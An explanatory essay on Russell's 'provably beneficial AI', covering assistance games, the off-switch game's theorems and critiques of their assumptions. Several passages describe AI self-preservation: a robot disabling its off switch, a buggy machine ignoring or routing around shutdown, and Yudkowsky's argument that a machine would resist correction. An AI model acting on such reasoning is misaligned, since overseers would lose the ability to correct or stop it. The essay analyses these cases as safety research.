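# Do the proofs behind Stuart Russell's "provably beneficial AI" apply to real people and real machines?

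## What Russell proposed and what was proved

Provably beneficial AI is a research program that the computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, laid out for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). It aims at machines that pursue what people want while being uncertain what that is, and at mathematical proofs that such machines benefit their users. The best-known result, which Russell and three colleagues proved in a simple model, is that a machine of this kind scores better on its own objective if it lets a person turn it off. The model contains one person, one machine and one decision, and the proof makes assumptions about each. Real people and real machines violate those assumptions to some degree. How much that matters depends on whether a small violation reduces the benefit a little or a lot, a question Russell himself raises.

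### The complaint about fixed objectives

Russell describes nearly all of AI as following a "standard model": people write down an objective, and the machine finds actions that achieve it. Similarly, control engineers minimize a cost function, and economists maximize utility or profit. The method suits chess, where the rules define winning. Russell argues that outside such artificial settings, people can seldom write down an objective completely and correctly, and that a capable machine will exploit whatever they left out. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) cite a textbook example in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up.

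Mistakes like this were easy to correct while machines were weak, because someone could switch the machine off, repair the objective and try again. Russell thinks this will stop working as machines improve. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it once somebody has turned it off, so a good plan includes disabling the switch, even if the robot has no survival instinct. The logician Moshe Vardi suggested forbidding the robot to disable its off switch. Russell replies that an intelligent machine that still gains by staying on would obey the rule but find another way to prevent shutdown, such as surrounding the switch with a moat full of piranhas. He therefore wants to remove the machine's incentive to prevent shutdown.

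To do that he proposes three principles, which he intends as guidance for researchers and not as laws for a machine to follow:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the outset the machine does not know what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes, ultimately, from how people behave.

Russell uses "preferences" broadly, to cover everything that would go into a person's choice between two lives she might lead if she could watch a detailed film of each. A machine built on these principles values its own survival only where that survival is useful to someone.

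A machine that is uncertain about its objective but can never learn more about it should act as if it had a fixed objective. If it gives equal odds to two possible objectives, for example, its best policy is to maximize their average, which is itself a fixed objective. Russell (2022) grants this in *If We Succeed*, but adds that the equivalence fails once the machine can receive further evidence about the objective, such as a person reaching for the off switch.

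### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a human, Harriet, and a machine, Robbie, share Harriet's payoff, but only Harriet knows what it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the original formal version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in 2016. A parameter $\theta$ stands for Harriet's preferences. Harriet sees $\theta$ at the start, while Robbie sees only a prior, the probabilities it gives to the possible values of $\theta$ before it has any evidence. At each step, both players observe the state of the world $s$ and each picks an action. Both then receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are Harriet's and Robbie's actions. Each sees what the other did, the world moves to a new state, and the process repeats. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted if the designer wishes.

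CIRL is named after inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique for inferring what someone wants from how they behave. In that technique, a machine watches an expert who acts as though the machine weren't there. In CIRL, Harriet knows that Robbie is watching and gains if Robbie learns what she wants, so she has a reason to teach.

Russell's paperclip game shows the effect in numbers. Harriet makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. Robbie then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The values of a paperclip and a staple add up to a dollar, and Robbie initially treats every split as equally likely. If paperclips are worth 45 cents to Harriet and staples 55, she would make two staples when working alone, for $1.10. In the game, Robbie responds to two staples by making 90 more, for a total of $50.60. If she makes one of each, Robbie makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. She therefore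 makes one of each, giving up ten cents on her own move to show Robbie that she is nearly indifferent. She does the same for any paperclip value between about 44.6 and 55.4 cents.

None of the theorems in the 2016 paper are about shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker, and that to play these strategies, the players need nothing from the history except the state of the world and Robbie's current probabilities over $\theta$. They also showed that behaving as if she were alone is not, in general, Harriet's best strategy. The best pair assumes that the two players can coordinate before the game begins, and the paper notes that a real system would have to cope without this.

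### The off-switch game

The shutdown result came in a second paper. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which appeared at a conference the following year, reduces the assistance game to one decision. Robbie is considering an action whose utility to Harriet is $U$. Harriet knows $U$, but Robbie has only a probability distribution over it. Robbie moves first and has three choices. It can act at once, which covers every way of bypassing Harriet, including disabling the switch. It can propose the action and wait for her decision. Or it can switch itself off, which has utility zero in the model.

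| Robbie's choice | Payoff if Harriet approves | Payoff if Harriet presses the switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Propose and wait | $U$ | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

In Russell's example, the action is to book Harriet into an expensive hotel. Robbie thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with all values equally likely. If Robbie books at once, the average value is therefore +10, and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. If Robbie waits, there is a 60 percent chance that Harriet approves the booking because its true value is positive, and the bookings she approves are worth +30 on average. In the other 40 percent of cases, she switches Robbie off and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, which is 8 more than booking at once. The gain comes from her veto, which removes a 40 percent chance of a booking worth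 −20 to her on average.

Waiting is also better when Robbie expects the booking to be bad for Harriet. If the range runs from −60 to +40, booking is worth −10 on average, so Robbie would drop the idea if asking her were not an option. Waiting is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, because Harriet can let the booking go ahead if she would like it.

The general result, Theorem 1 of the paper, assumes that Harriet is rational, so that she approves exactly when $U$ is zero or more. Waiting then yields the larger of $U$ and 0, whatever $U$ turns out to be. Robbie's incentive to wait, $\Delta$, is the gap between the expected utility of waiting and that of its best alternative:

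$$\Delta = E[\max(U, 0)] - \max(E[U], 0) \geq 0$$

The proof is short. The larger of $U$ and 0 is never less than either, so its average, which is the value of waiting, is at least the average of $U$ (the value of acting) and at least 0 (the value of switching off). If Robbie gives some probability to $U$ being positive and some to its being negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives.

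This holds even when Robbie is nearly sure that the action is good, though the incentive may then be tiny. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, reworks the hotel example with a range from −10 to +90. Booking at once is worth 40 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The theorem still applies, but the advantage of waiting falls from 8 in the first case to 0.5. Russell accepts that Robbie will sometimes go ahead without asking, because Harriet's time is valuable. With these numbers, Robbie would do so if the time that asking takes were worth more than 8 in the first case or more than 0.5 in the second.

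The machine's reason to wait depends on the link between Harriet's decision and $U$. If a fair coin made the decision instead, waiting in the original example would be worth 5, half the value of booking outright. A machine has no reason to risk a shutdown that carries no information about whether its plan was bad, a point Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make by comparing the switch to lightning.

They describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to a known theorem about the value of information. In the version that I. J. Good proved in 1967, an agent never lowers its expected utility by learning something at no cost before it chooses among a set of actions. It can still take the action it would have taken in ignorance, and sometimes what it learns will point to a better one. If Robbie could find out at no cost whether the hotel was good for Harriet, it would book if the hotel was good and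 hold off if it was bad, and the expected utility would again be 18. Neth notes that the analogy is imperfect, because Good's agent makes its own choice after learning the information, while a Robbie that defers has handed the choice to Harriet. The two are equivalent only if Robbie, on hearing her answer, would have done what she decided.

### What the theorem assumes

The result as stated needs four things to be true.

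- Harriet has a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is for her, and she chooses by it.
- Robbie's beliefs allow for her true preferences, and Robbie updates them correctly. A Robbie whose range for the hotel ran from +5 to +60 would see nothing to gain by waiting, however much Harriet in fact disliked the place.
- Harriet knows enough to judge the proposal. In the game she knows $U$ itself, so no fact about the hotel can surprise her later.
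- Robbie really is a machine that solves this game, which means that it computes expected utilities for Harriet and takes the action with the highest. Neth grants this for the sake of argument, but observes that nothing in the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule.

### Rigid beams

Russell acknowledges that the proofs depend on their assumptions. In *Human Compatible* he calls the phrase "provably beneficial" "an aspiration rather than a promise". He explains that a proof only draws out what its assumptions already contain. This is not a problem for mathematicians, because they define the objects they reason about. But a proof that a certain kind of AI system won't kill people needs assumptions that are true of actual systems and people. Otherwise it is only a proof about "an imaginary world".

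Imaginary worlds can still be useful, and Russell's example is the rigid beam. Engineers often calculate the forces in a structure as if its beams could not bend, although all real beams do. If the calculated forces would bend a real steel beam only very slightly, the real structure will behave almost exactly like the imaginary one, and the engineer can trust the answer. But when huge forces push on a beam from both ends, a slight bend gives those forces a sideways effect, which bends the beam further and so increases the sideways effect, until the beam fails. The engineer then has to redo the analysis with a flexible beam. This beam is also an idealization, since real steel has tiny flaws that can grow into cracks, but a less harmful one.

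Russell says that assuming a rational human is a bit like assuming a rigid beam, and "probably much worse", because people are not even close to rational. He reports that the insights from the theorems still hold with some randomness in human behavior, but says it is far from clear what happens with the further complexities of real people. His comparison also implies, though he doesn't say so, that measuring how irrational people are would not settle whether the theorem applies to them. The same slightly flexible beam can be safe under one load and fail under another, and whether the theorem applies similarly depends on how much a given decision relies on human judgment. For example, a margin of 8 allows for larger mistakes than a margin of 0.5.

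Russell also warns that when a safety proof fails, researchers will be tempted to strengthen the assumptions until the proof works. He wants them to change the machine's design instead. He treats a few assumptions as unavoidable because, if they are false, "we might as well go home". One is that people have roughly coherent and fairly stable preferences about the future, since otherwise "beneficial" would not refer to anything.

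Russell hopes for a much broader theorem than Theorem 1. It would start from a description of a machine's components, how they connect to each other and to the environment, and the learning algorithms inside them. It would then show that, with very high probability, the machine's behavior comes very close in value to the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could achieve for humans. The guarantee would have to hold however intelligent the components became. It would cover only near-optimal behavior because truly optimal behavior is almost certainly beyond any computer, and it would be probabilistic because a machine that learns can always encounter a freak run of evidence. Even such a theorem would have gaps, because real machines can fail in ways that the mathematical description leaves out, as when an eavesdropper recovers a password from the sound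 of the keyboard. Russell says that researchers are a long way from proving any such theorem for really intelligent machines in the real world.

He has not always been so guarded. In a set of lecture slides, Russell follows the informal off-switch argument with "Theorem: Robot is provably beneficial", which is much more than Theorem 1 proves. The book's wording better reflects his position, and his later statements mostly match it. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) said he thinks researchers can prove "under certain assumptions" that people will be happy with what a machine does when it solves an assistance game. He also said that nobody should throw away ChatGPT and buy such a machine yet, and that it is "really important" to understand how far real humans fall short of rationality when they play these games.

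## The assumption that people choose according to their preferences

Theorem 1 assumes that Harriet has a stable utility function and that her choices reveal it. Either assumption can fail without the other. A chess player who blunders into checkmate has a clear preference for winning, but his move is bad evidence of it. Someone torn between a job abroad and staying near her parents may have no settled preference for her choice to reveal. Most of the research, starting with the off-switch paper itself, is about mistakes like the chess player's.

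### Random mistakes

In the second half of *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop the perfectly rational Harriet and make her noisily rational, meaning that she chooses better options more often and errs less as more is at stake. She lets an action of utility $U$ go ahead with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-U/\beta)}$$

where $\beta$ measures the noise in her choices. At $\beta = 0$ she never errs, and as $\beta$ grows her decision approaches a coin toss. With $\beta = 1$ she lets through an action worth −1 about 27 percent of the time, but one worth −5 less than 1 percent of the time.

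Applying this formula to the two hotels discussed above gives the following values for waiting.

| Noise ($\beta$) | Chance that Harriet approves a booking worth −10 | Value of waiting, range −40 to +60 (booking at once: 10) | Value of waiting, range −10 to +90 (booking at once: 40) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 18 | 40.5 |
| 1 | under 0.01% | 17.98 | 40.48 |
| 10 | 27% | 16.5 | 39.5 |
| 40 | 44% | 10.3 | 32.4 |

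A little noise in Harriet's choices lowers Robbie's expected payoff by almost nothing, because her mistakes fall mostly on bookings that hardly matter to her. At $\beta = 10$, though, Robbie still asks about the first hotel but books the second without asking, giving up the off switch for a gain of half a point. Robbie's expected payoff changes gradually as the noise increases, but its choice between waiting and acting changes abruptly.

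Theorem 2 of the paper gives the general condition for the case where Robbie's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Robbie's incentive to wait is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $E[\pi'(U)]$ is the average slope of $\pi$, or how quickly Harriet becomes more likely to approve as the action gets better. $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that she overrules what Robbie would have done on its own. The term $|\mu| \Pr(C)$ is the expected loss from those interventions if they had no connection with $U$, and the other term is the gain from their connection with $U$. Robbie therefore waits if it is uncertain enough and if Harriet's approval follows $U$ closely enough. If she became less likely to approve, on average, as actions got better, Robbie would never gain by waiting.

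When Robbie is certain of $U$, the variance is zero and only the expected loss from Harriet's errors remains. Corollary 1 follows from this. If Robbie is certain, it waits only when Harriet is perfectly rational, and even then it gains nothing by waiting. Any chance of error, however small, makes waiting the worse choice. Suppose Robbie knows that an action is worth 5. With $\beta = 1$, waiting is worth 4.97, so Robbie acts.

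Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a machine should sometimes behave like this, and give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, the toddler can't judge its driving, and it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. But a Robbie that is wrongly certain does the same calculation, and it may ignore a competent adult.

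In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) found the same pattern when Robbie had to learn Harriet's utilities from examples. They simulated 1,000 games in which Robbie first saw 30 of Harriet's noisy comparisons between options. When Robbie kept only a single best estimate of her utilities, it never waited for her.

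Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that neither the normal distribution nor the noisily rational formula (which they call "soft-max") is typically realistic. Their own analysis allows any distribution of beliefs. They treat a fallible Harriet as a lottery between one who maximizes her utility and one who minimizes it. Benavoli and colleagues call the utility-minimizing human unrealistic, and as psychology it is, but when there are only two options, choosing wrongly and minimizing utility are the same thing. The value of waiting becomes

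$$p^+ r^+ e^+ + p^- (1 - r^-)\, e^-$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities that the action is good or bad for Harriet, $e^+$ and $e^-$ are its average utilities in those two cases, and $r^+$ and $r^-$ are her chances of deciding correctly. If Harriet errs equally often whatever the stakes, Robbie stops asking about the first hotel when her error rate passes about 31 percent. For the second hotel the limit is about 1.2 percent.

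The formula is less general than Wängberg and colleagues suggest. It multiplies average error rates by average utilities, which is exact only if Harriet's chance of error doesn't vary with the size of the gain or loss. But a noisily rational Harriet errs less often when more is at stake. For the first hotel with $\beta = 10$, the formula gives 14.6, while the true value of waiting is 16.5. Still, the two calculations together show that how often Harriet errs matters less than which decisions she gets wrong. If she errs mainly on trivial decisions, she can err quite often before Robbie stops consulting her.

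### Systematic mistakes

A noisily rational Harriet picks the best option more often than any other, so if Robbie watches her for long enough, her mistakes average out. But people also make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose Harriet wants to save for retirement but puts it off every month. If Robbie assumes she is noisily rational, it will become more confident each month that she doesn't want to save.

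Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that Robbie can't work out both Harriet's biases and her preferences just by watching her, unless it makes further assumptions. They model Harriet as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes her biases. Even if Robbie knew exactly what she would do in every situation, every possible reward function would fit, because for each one there is some planner that would turn it into exactly her behavior.

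One of these alternatives reverses Harriet's preferences. A Harriet who wants cheap hotels and chooses sensibly behaves exactly like one who wants expensive hotels but always picks the option she likes least. If Robbie believed she was the second kind, it would take her veto of a plan as evidence that she wanted the plan to go ahead.

Choosing the simplest explanation would not reliably identify what Harriet wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing both takes very little extra code, so the backwards Harriet is about as simple as the real one. Some absurd explanations are probably simpler than the truth, such as that Harriet wants nothing and only follows her habits, or that she wants whatever she does and is therefore perfectly rational.

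The explanation that people would accept is longer because it has to describe the messy details of human biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Slovic and Tversky (1974) studied the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles where many people's answers violate expected utility theory. Their participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

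Yet people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like, and that nobody could have learned these from observation alone. So their theorem shows only that preferences can't be learned from behavior without any assumptions. Even the modest assumption that people usually get easy choices right would eliminate the backwards Harriet. The remaining question is how accurate the assumptions have to be.

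### How much error the inference can bear

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a model of how a person's behavior depends on her reward function. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, computer scientists at Oxford, have studied what happens when that model is wrong. Their *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) begins with a favorable result. Suppose Robbie assumes that Harriet is noisily rational, and she isn't quite. With enough data, Robbie will still learn a reward function that has the same best course of action as hers, provided that she takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. Her errors can otherwise follow any pattern. If Robbie assumes that she is perfectly rational, any departure from perfect rationality removes the guarantee.

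But knowing the best course of action is often not enough. A machine that can't achieve the best outcome has to know which of the others Harriet would prefer. Robbie can learn her full ranking of possible courses of action only if the noisily rational model is right about everything except how noisy she is.

These results concern exact agreement, so they leave open whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct answer. In 2022 Skalse and Abate presumed that a model with a slightly wrong discount rate would still give a nearly correct answer. The discount rate sets how much less a reward counts for each step that Harriet must wait for it. At 0.95, a reward one step away counts 95 percent as much as one now. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that this is not guaranteed.

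Their Theorem 4 uses a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. At 0, two reward functions rank all courses of action identically, and at 0.5 they are nearly unrelated. The theorem covers every model of behavior in which "potential shaping", explained below, makes no difference to what a person does. This includes both the perfectly rational and the noisily rational models. If such a model assumes a different discount rate from Harriet's, there is no guaranteed bound smaller than 0.5 on the distance between the inferred reward function and her true one. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next, however close the two rates are.

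Potential shaping adds a bonus for entering a situation and a matching penalty for leaving it. If the discount rate is right, the two cancel and don't affect behavior, so Robbie can't infer from Harriet's behavior whether her reward function contains them. A slightly wrong rate leaves a residue. For example, if the rates are 0.95 and 0.949, a bonus of 1,000 leaves about 1 on every visit. Since the bonus can be any size, the residue can outweigh everything else Harriet cares about.

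Skalse and Abate proved similar results for small errors in the observed behavior and in the model of how the environment works. They note that published estimates of human discount rates vary fairly widely. There is also plenty of evidence that people don't discount at a constant rate.

This is a worst-case result. It shows that a guarantee can fail when the assumption is even slightly wrong, but the guarantee has to cover every reward function the theorem allows, including strange ones with enormous bonuses and penalties that almost cancel. Robbie has a prior, and a sensible prior would make such reward functions very unlikely. Skalse and Abate point out that their negative results may not hold when the possible reward functions are restricted, and they left a fuller treatment of priors to later work. The results also matter less for the off-switch game than for Russell's broader plan of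 learning preferences from behavior. To benefit from Harriet's veto, Robbie needs her to veto bad actions more often than good ones, but it doesn't need to know her whole reward function.

### Modeling people as they are

In chapter 9 of *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes that machines learn how human thinking works. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, he played some moves that guaranteed his defeat. A machine should conclude that he wanted to win but couldn't calculate far enough ahead, not that he wanted to lose. To infer preferences from behavior, a machine therefore has to know something about the mental processes that connect the two. Russell regards this as a large research problem for AI, psychology and neuroscience.

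This is a reasonable answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, because a theory of human thinking would supply the kind of assumption that they say behavior can't. They are less hopeful about one version of it, which treats biases as the best use of limited brainpower in the environments where people evolved. They think this version would be extremely difficult to carry out, and object that it confuses what people want with what evolution selected for.

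Researchers have tried building particular biases into the model by hand. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists work on people who overweight the near future and people who are sensitive to risk. It also describes a 2021 study in which Chan and colleagues tested many models of bias from psychology. They found that a wrong model can produce large errors in the inferred reward function, and that making the model more accurate reduces those errors. This is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems, but it doesn't establish how accurate a model of a real person would have to be. Orsini and colleagues (2021) found detectable differences between data from human subjects and data generated by the standard models.

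The alternative is to learn the biases from data, which Rohin Shah and colleagues at CHAI, Russell's center at Berkeley, tried in 2019. Their method still needed assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann had shown to be necessary. One option was to learn how a person plans from their behavior on some tasks where their reward function was already known. The other was to start with a model of a nearly rational person and use the data to adjust it toward the person's actual biases. Armstrong and Mindermann called the work a promising first try. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the biases and the reward function in separate steps raises significant practical difficulties.

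Both options are hard for Robbie to use. An experimenter can set a known reward function in a laboratory by paying people to reach a target, but nobody can write down the objective for the decisions that Russell most worries about. Starting from near-rationality works only if Harriet is nearly rational, which is the assumption in question.

### Whether there is one utility function to learn

The discussion so far has assumed that Harriet has a utility function and considered how well Robbie can find it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) reject that assumption. They deny that people are noisily rational, that a utility function can adequately represent human preferences, and that preferences adequately represent values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that developers fine-tune language models on people's preferences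 as if those preferences were uniform and never changed.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) bases a similar objection on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function puts all outcomes in a single order. If Berlin is right, no such order exists, so a machine can't learn it from any amount of data about Harriet. Spizzirri names assistance games among his targets. He thinks that assuming people have a utility function is already a claim about values, and that the claim is false.

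Benavoli and colleagues work out how this would affect the off-switch game. Suppose Harriet cares about a hotel's price and comfort, but has no fixed rate of exchange between them. If one hotel is cheaper and the other more comfortable, neither is better for her overall. When she has to pick, she weighs price and comfort differently on different occasions, so her choices vary. Benavoli and colleagues prove that Robbie will see behavior much like that of a noisily rational person, and that it will look noisiest when price and comfort conflict. A Robbie that is certain of its estimates will treat her as unreliable and stop deferring to her, as in Corollary 1, even though she hasn't made a mistake.

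As a remedy, they propose letting Harriet answer that neither option is better. Robbie then learns several utility functions for her instead of one. They prove that if Harriet is rational in this wider sense, no alternative to waiting is better by all of her utility functions. This restores part of Theorem 1, but the result is weaker because in many cases waiting isn't better by all of them either.

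Spizzirri thinks that methods of this sort only postpone the problem. Eventually the machine has to choose one action, so it must weigh the values somehow, choose arbitrarily or ask a person each time, and he says that asking each time doesn't scale. In the off-switch game, Russell wants the machine to ask, but asking is a less useful safeguard if Harriet's answer to a hard question depends on which weights she happens to apply that day.

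Russell's point that "beneficial" means nothing unless people have roughly coherent preferences works against the view that there is nothing for a machine to satisfy, but not against Benavoli and colleagues, who think that people have real preferences which don't all fit on one scale. A hotel that is both cheaper and more comfortable benefits Harriet even if she has no exchange rate between money and comfort. But Theorem 1 requires $U$ to be a single number that is either positive or negative, and there may be no such number for a hotel that is cheaper but less comfortable.

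## The assumption that the machine's beliefs are sound

Even if Harriet does have a utility function and chooses by it, Robbie has to start from a prior that somebody wrote, and everything it later concludes about her depends on that prior. As it learns more about her, it has less reason to ask.

Russell thinks this is harmless if what Robbie has learned is true. If Robbie knows exactly what Harriet wants, it gains nothing by asking her, but she also has no reason to stop it. The problem arises when Robbie's prior excludes the truth. In the paperclip game, suppose that a paperclip is worth 12 cents to Harriet, but Robbie's prior allows only values between 25 and 75 cents. As she keeps choosing staples, Robbie becomes convinced that the value is 25 cents, the nearest figure it considers possible. It then behaves like a machine with a fixed and incorrect objective.

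Whether this mistake harms Harriet depends on Robbie's options. With the game's original options it does no harm, because making 90 staples is the best choice whether a paperclip is worth 12 cents or 25. But suppose Robbie makes the same 13-cent error when the options are 90 staples or 300 paperclips. At 25 cents a paperclip, the staples are worth $67.50 and the paperclips $75.00, so Robbie makes the paperclips without asking. Harriet actually values the paperclips at $36.00 and the staples at $79.20.

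A prior can also leave out something Harriet cares about. In Russell's example, Robbie is working on the climate, and its prior includes sea level, temperature, rainfall and so on as things she may care about, but not the color of the sky. If turning the sky orange would slightly improve the things the prior includes, Robbie will do it.

Russell's remedy is for Robbie never to rule out a preference that Harriet could have. The prior must leave room for any number of features that nobody has thought of, so that when Robbie can't explain her choices, it can look for a feature it has missed. Computing with such a broad prior is a separate problem, and Russell wrote in 2019 that he knew of no working example. Still, Robbie wouldn't have to identify the missing feature before acting. People rarely make choices that reveal how they feel about the color of the sky, but if Robbie suspects that its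 list of features is incomplete, it has a reason to ask before changing that color.

### A sign error

Programmers can also make mistakes. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a small game around a one-character bug. Robbie can take a safe action, worth 1 to Harriet, or a risky one, worth $2 - 52\theta$. $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only Harriet knows which. She recommends an action, and Robbie decides.

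A correctly programmed Robbie infers $\theta$ from Harriet's recommendation and does what she wants. But one machine in ten has a plus sign in place of the minus, and so calculates the value of the risky action as $2 + 52\theta$. That is at least 2 whatever $\theta$ is, so the faulty Robbie takes the risky action no matter what she recommends. Learning about Harriet makes this worse, because a faulty machine that became certain $\theta$ was 1 would calculate the risky action's value as 54.

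In 5 percent of games the machine is faulty and $\theta$ is 1. Harriet then loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 across all games. In the other 95 percent she can get at most 2, so no strategy gives her a positive expected value. An off switch she can use once the risky action is under way doesn't help, because the faulty Robbie calculates that carrying on is worth more than shutting down and ignores the order.

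Carey then hard-wires the shutdown so that Robbie obeys the order whatever it believes. Harriet can now do well by recommending the safe action and shutting Robbie down if it takes the risky one anyway. She gets 1 from each of the nine sound machines and 0 from the faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

This stops working if Robbie can route around the switch, because the faulty machine will do so and the loss of 50 returns. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because the sound machines then shut down too and Harriet gets nothing. Another option is a reward equal to what Robbie expects to lose by shutting down. Harriet can then still come out ahead if avoiding the switch is slightly worse for Robbie than not avoiding it, but not if avoiding it brings a tiny gain, perhaps because Robbie can use the switch's parts for something else.

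Carey chose the numbers to make Harriet lose. If only one machine in a hundred had the bug, it would reduce her average payoff by 0.25 per game, and the game would be worth playing. The expected loss falls smoothly as the bug becomes less likely, but a bug that looks small in the code can still lose her 50 when it occurs.

Robbie might be able to detect that its own model is wrong. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, proposed a test for this in 2017. As Carey describes it, Robbie first follows Harriet's recommendations for a fixed number of steps, then checks how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are good, Robbie starts to act on its own judgment, and if not, it defers to her from then on. In a repeated version of Carey's game, this test should catch the sign error when it matters. The faulty Robbie expects Harriet to recommend the risky action, but when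 $\theta$ is 1 it would see her recommend the safe one.

Carey answers with an example of a fault that the test can't detect. Suppose Harriet repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but Robbie's software treats the two as the same action and always performs the bad one when Robbie acts for itself. Robbie predicts her choices perfectly and passes the test, then keeps performing the bad action. If the good action was to shut down, Robbie will ignore every later order to shut down.

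Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that works even if the prior and the reward function are wrong, and whose code people can verify separately. The rest of the machine must also have no incentive to remove or bypass that module. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such a system in the CIRL framework, but doesn't construct one.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a more general objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. The version below adds numbers for illustration.

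1. Robbie is unsure which of several utility functions is the right one, and no single outcome does well by all of them.
2. Whichever one is right, people acting on their own do fairly well by it, because what they pursue is similar to it.
3. If Robbie can only guess or shut down, it may therefore prefer to shut down. Say that two candidates remain, equally likely. A compromise scores 50 out of 100 by either one, while people acting without Robbie score 60 by the right one.
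4. But Robbie can also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which candidate is right, and then pursue that one, for a score near 100. Studying people will work because, by premise 2, their behavior depends on which candidate is right.
5. Robbie can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.
6. For any prior that people currently know how to write, the utility function Robbie ends up with will probably be far from what they want.

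If all six hold, an intelligent enough Robbie resists correction just as a machine with a fixed, wrong objective would. Designers can't avoid this by making human behavior uninformative to Robbie, because Robbie would then have no reason to think that people would do better without it.

The blogger Scott Alexander explained the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) and published replies from Russell and Yudkowsky. Alexander imagines a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. It has a reason to keep people around only until it learns the color.

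Russell replied that the MIRI argument "simply seems to misunderstand the CHAI proposal". A machine could become certain of such a goal only if its prior gave zero probability to everything else that people might want. Without that mistake, the objection is much weaker, because if the prior includes the truth and Robbie learns correctly, then by the time it has nothing left to learn, it knows that people don't want it to kill them to make paperclips.

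He also disputed the fourth step. Staying on and observing is an action, which Robbie can propose to Harriet like any other. It might use scarce resources or block a railway line, and unless Robbie is certain that Harriet would allow it, Robbie does better by letting her decide. This follows from Theorem 1 as long as Robbie believes that Harriet decides by the same utility function that Robbie is trying to maximize, as it does in an assistance game. In Yudkowsky's argument, people pursue something merely similar to Robbie's target, so a shutdown order may only mean that they want something else.

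The shutdown guarantee can also fail if the game lasts longer. Suppose Harriet presses the switch to stop Robbie from booking the hotel, but Robbie could otherwise have proposed a different hotel tomorrow, with the same range of −40 to +60. That proposal is worth 18 by the earlier calculation, so even a Robbie with sound beliefs has a reason to cancel the booking but stay on. This failure is mild, since Robbie still doesn't book the hotel she rejected. The designers can restore the guarantee by letting Harriet answer "don't book it, but stay on". If she presses the switch anyway, Robbie can infer that she expects nothing good from its other proposals either.

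Russell had compared his approach to writing a program for square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves, but he said that this makes no progress on shutdown. People would never need to switch off a machine with a perfect rule, and a machine with a flawed rule would stop them from correcting the flaw. He argued that for such a machine, "it's never the best course of action to let yourself be shut down". He added that a machine stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which may be well before it is certain. If he is right, giving the truth a small probability at the start may not be enough for the machine to find it.

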